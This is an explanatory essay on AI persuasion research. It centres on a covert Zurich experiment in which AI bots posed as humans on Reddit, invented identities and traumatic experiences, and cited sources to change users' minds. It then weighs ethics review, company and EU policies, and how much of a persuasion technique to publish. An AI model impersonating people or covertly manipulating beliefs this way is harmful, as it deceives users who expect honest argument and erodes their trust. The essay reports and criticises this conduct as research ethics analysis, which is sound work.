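The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) gives both sides' statements. The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They said they had checked every comment for harm, that revealing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The moderators replied that they often help researchers who ask first, and that these researchers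 had manipulated users instead of observing them. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University feared lasting damage to the forum, since its users could no longer trust that they were arguing with people.

An ethics committee had reviewed the project in advance. Swissinfo reports that the committee received it in April 2024 as one of four planned tests, the only one with AI bots. According to Sharwood in The Register, the moderators said that the researchers later changed the design without another review. The committee couldn't have stopped the experiment in any case. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university called the committee's assessments recommendations without legal force.

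The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but said it had no power over publication, and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate given their importance. Reddit banned the accounts and began making legal demands. Its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers then decided not to publish. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

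By then the main result was already public. The researchers had shared a draft reporting that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did, and Retraction Watch had saved a copy. Reddit also let the moderators release an archive of the AI comments.

Jaidka and Ahmed used another AI model to label 1,532 of the comments in that archive. The bot claimed an identity or experience of its own in 43% of them and appealed to outside sources, such as studies or laws, in 75%. Nearly all the comments disagreed with or corrected the other person, though most also conceded something. In earlier studies of the forum, most human comments made no claim to authority. The archive doesn't identify which version of the AI wrote each comment, and Jaidka and Ahmed didn't compare the comments that won deltas with those that didn't. Their analysis therefore doesn't show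 which of the AI's techniques worked.

So both the headline and the techniques became public despite the decision not to publish. That decision mainly deprived other researchers of a full, peer-reviewed account they could have used to judge whether to believe the headline.

### Harm to participants and danger from the findings

This dispute mixed the question of whether the experiment had wronged the people in it with the question of whether its findings would help manipulators.

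The first question has a fairly clear answer. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that study participants are providing a service, so researchers have to inform them about the risks even when these are low. The Zurich researchers didn't ask for consent, and they had AI lie about rape and trauma to people who had come for an honest argument. But they had already committed that wrong by March 2025, and withholding the results couldn't undo it.

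The university defended publication partly by saying that risks such as trauma were minimal. This is a poor argument, because any trauma would have come from talking to the bots, not from a paper about them. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the moderators feared publication would encourage more experiments of this kind, which is a better argument. Similarly, under the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research, journals should not accept reports of research that broke its principles. But refusing to publish also penalizes people who did nothing wrong, including forum users who might want to know how easily a bot can persuade them.

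An experiment can treat its participants well and still produce findings that are easy to misuse. Participants in the Levers study gave informed consent and received a debriefing, but the study explains how to make a chatbot on an ordinary laptop much more persuasive. The finding that AI wins arguments on Reddit seems to pose little danger, because manipulators can't do much with it.

Researchers can also study hidden persuasion without experimenting on people who haven't consented. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which participants agreed at the start that they might encounter persuasive information. A monitoring system immediately alerted the researchers to sensitive or unsafe exchanges. The warning may have made participants a little more wary, but after eight weeks they had probably stopped thinking about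 it.

Costello and colleagues took similar care when their chatbot argued for conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) says that the consent form warned people that some information might be inaccurate, and that everyone exposed to the false claims had to complete a corrective debriefing before leaving. OpenAI tested its models on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview instead of experimenting on users, and the forum's moderators contrasted this approach with the Zurich team's.

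Researchers still publish covert experiments. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) used automated accounts to give awards to Reddit users who hadn't consented, and some of the accounts claimed to be human. The researchers considered this a mild deception and judged it impractical to tell people afterwards. An unexpected award is much less intrusive than an invented story about rape, but there is no agreement on where between them to set the limit.

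### How AI developers and regulators treat persuasion

AI companies decide for themselves which risks to measure. In December 2023, OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, a policy for severe risks from its models, and promised to track persuasion as one of four categories. It dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025, less than two weeks before the Zurich experiment became public. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit the framework, which covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It planned to address persuasion through rules for its models' behavior, limits on using them for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

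This is partly reasonable, because a ten-point shift on an opinion scale is hard to link to harm of that size. But after the change, the framework no longer required OpenAI to rate a new model's persuasiveness before release, so the public may learn less about how changes in training, like those OpenAI made to GPT-4o, affect persuasiveness.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. This is difficult to measure because no ethics committee would approve an experiment that caused severe harm, so the company's published experiments use small stakes.

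The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also treats harmful manipulation as a major risk. It is one of four risks that companies with the most advanced models must always assess. Signing the code is voluntary, but OpenAI signed, so it has agreed to assess a risk for the EU that it removed from its own framework. Companies send their full risk reports to the European Commission's AI Office, but they have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying legal duties.

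All three policies concern AI models and their use, so like the AI Act's ban on manipulation, they don't cover transfer.

### Experiments that stay private

Most persuasion experiments are never published. Online shops, political campaigns and app developers run A/B tests but have no reason to share the results with competitors. Outsiders seldom see them, and the release of Upworthy's headline tests was an unusual exception.

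Publishing can even look like a mistake to a company. Swissinfo compares the Zurich case with the 2014 outcry over an experiment in which Facebook secretly altered users' feeds to see how their friends' positive and negative posts affected their mood. People found out because a paper described the experiment. A company that saw the reaction could reasonably have decided to keep experimenting and stop publishing.

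Strict rules for academics could therefore leave the public knowing less while companies learn as much as before. The EU's Digital Services Act partly remedies this by letting approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The detailed rules, in force since October 2025, give A/B test results as an example of data they can request. But this right of access doesn't cover data held by political consultancies, small shops or companies that sell sales-coaching software.

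### Openness, layers, vetted access and early review

Private testing is one of the best arguments for publishing everything. If large companies already know what persuades people, secrecy in universities mostly keeps that knowledge from regulators, small charities and the targets. Some of the sensitive data is already public. Arguments on r/changemyview are marked with whether they changed someone's mind, and the Zurich team trained a model on them. Open transcripts would also let other people find mistakes, as happened with the flawed attack on the HAWK signature scheme.

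But chat transcripts are hard to publish safely, even apart from the risk of misuse, because people explain their political views in them and mention their jobs, illnesses and families. Removing names may not stop a neighbour from recognizing a participant. Publishing the transcripts in full would require participants to agree beforehand, and those who agreed might not be typical. Transcripts from a randomized experiment are also probably better training data than deltas, which people award in public and for many reasons.

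Researchers can also release a study in layers, publishing the result and a description of the technique but holding back anything that someone could use immediately, as Liu and colleagues did. Most readers lose nothing, since they were never going to run the prompts. But AI makes some layers easy to reconstruct, because anyone can paste a description of a technique into a chatbot and ask for a prompt that applies it.

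Researchers who need the withheld material could apply to see it. This would allow independent checks without giving every reader the means to train a persuasion model. But somebody would have to decide who qualifies, which was one of the problems that defeated the plan to redact the bird flu papers, and researchers at famous universities would probably get approval more easily. The AI Security Institute's policy doesn't currently allow even this kind of access to transcripts. As a compromise, the institute could run analysis code that outsiders send in and return only totals and averages. Someone could then recount the claims in the debater study without reading the conversations.

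The last position is that all of these measures come too late. Once a team has trained a persuasive model, somebody has to guard it, and researchers who have spent two years on a project will want to publish. A reviewer who saw the plan before training began could ask whether the team needs to train a persuasion model or could answer the same question by comparing existing prompts.

Ordinary ethics committees are not set up to ask whether others could misuse a study's findings. Under US federal rules, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying those findings among the risks of the research. Yale and Columbia classed the eight-week stealth experiment as exempt from full review, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same for the conspiracy experiments. Those exemptions may have been fair judgements about the participants, but they are not evidence about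 misuse by others. A second review is possible, since the AI Security Institute's research assurance board approved both the Levers study and the debater study, in addition to the university committees.

Early review has limits too. Reviewers can't know which technique will be most persuasive before it is tested. The Zurich case also suggests that review achieves little if its advice isn't binding and researchers can change the design afterwards. And early review doesn't cover companies that don't submit their experiments to anyone.

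Persuasion research probably needs a combination of these positions. A project to train a reward model needs a special misuse review because the finished model could be copied indefinitely if it leaked, but a survey that compares six fundraising letters doesn't. The argument for letting outsiders check withheld transcripts is strong in either case, because a finding that nobody else can check may be wrong.

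### One finding in four layers

The Levers study's finding about information shows how much it matters what researchers release. Each row of the table adds something to the row above it.

| Layer | Example | Who gains most | Misuse it mainly helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | One prompt beat the basic prompt by 2.29 pp | Regulators, and anyone deciding whether to invest in persuasion | Little by itself |
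| Description | Lead with facts the person is unlikely to know | Human persuaders, and people who want to recognize the technique | Transfer |
| Ready-to-use prompt | An instruction of about 135 words | People who run chatbots, and researchers testing defences | Substitution and assistance |
| Outcome-marked transcripts or a trained model | 56,283 conversations, or the reward model built from them | People who train AI, and researchers looking for unnamed techniques | Substitution |

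Regulators can learn from the effect size that instructions matter more than personal data. A manipulator can also learn from it that better prompts are worth looking for, but not what to put in them.

Anyone who reads the description can try the technique, a teacher or health worker as easily as a fraudster. But this technique doesn't seem to help human persuaders much, and it is hard for their targets to spot.

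The prompt is useful to people who have a chatbot. Withholding it would reduce their persuasive effect by at most about 2.3 points, because chatbots persuade well even with the basic prompt. The reduction would be smaller in practice, since they could write a similar prompt from the description. Publishing the prompt also helps researchers who test defences, as it helped Rauchfleisch and Jungherr.

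The fourth layer is harder to replace. To train a reward model like the one in the Levers study from scratch, someone would need conversations with opinions measured before and after. At the £12 an hour that participants earned in the debater study, and nine minutes per conversation, this would cost at least

$$56{,}283 \times \frac{9}{60} \times \text{£}12 \approx \text{£}101{,}000.$$

The true cost would be higher, because participants also spend time answering questions and recruitment companies charge fees. This cost is enough to deter a lone fraudster but not a national political party or a large scam gang. A company that runs a sales chatbot may not need to pay for data, because it already has thousands of conversations and knows which customers bought something. Holding back the transcripts and the reward model therefore protects people mainly from small groups that have some technical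 skill but no data of their own.

None of this does much to stop human persuaders from learning the technique, because they need only its description, and researchers can't really withhold that. A paper reporting only that "strategy C" beat the basic prompt by 2.29 points would be useless to other scientists, who couldn't repeat the experiment or tell whether the comparison was fair. Secrecy would also depend on everyone who took part keeping quiet, including the debaters who saw the AI's prompt during their coaching.

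Withholding transcripts can slow transfer when nobody has yet worked out what the technique is. The unexplained part of the reward model's gain may come from such a technique. Someone with the marked transcripts could search for the pattern and write it down as a rule. But the people best placed to warn the public about it would need the same transcripts to find it.

Some descriptions are also much more useful than "use more facts". A canvasser who has read about asking people to plan when, where and how they will sign a petition knows the whole technique and doesn't need the prompt, the transcripts or an AI. If researchers discovered an equally simple but much more powerful technique, withholding their data would do almost nothing to stop human manipulators, so the researchers would have to decide whether to describe the technique at all.
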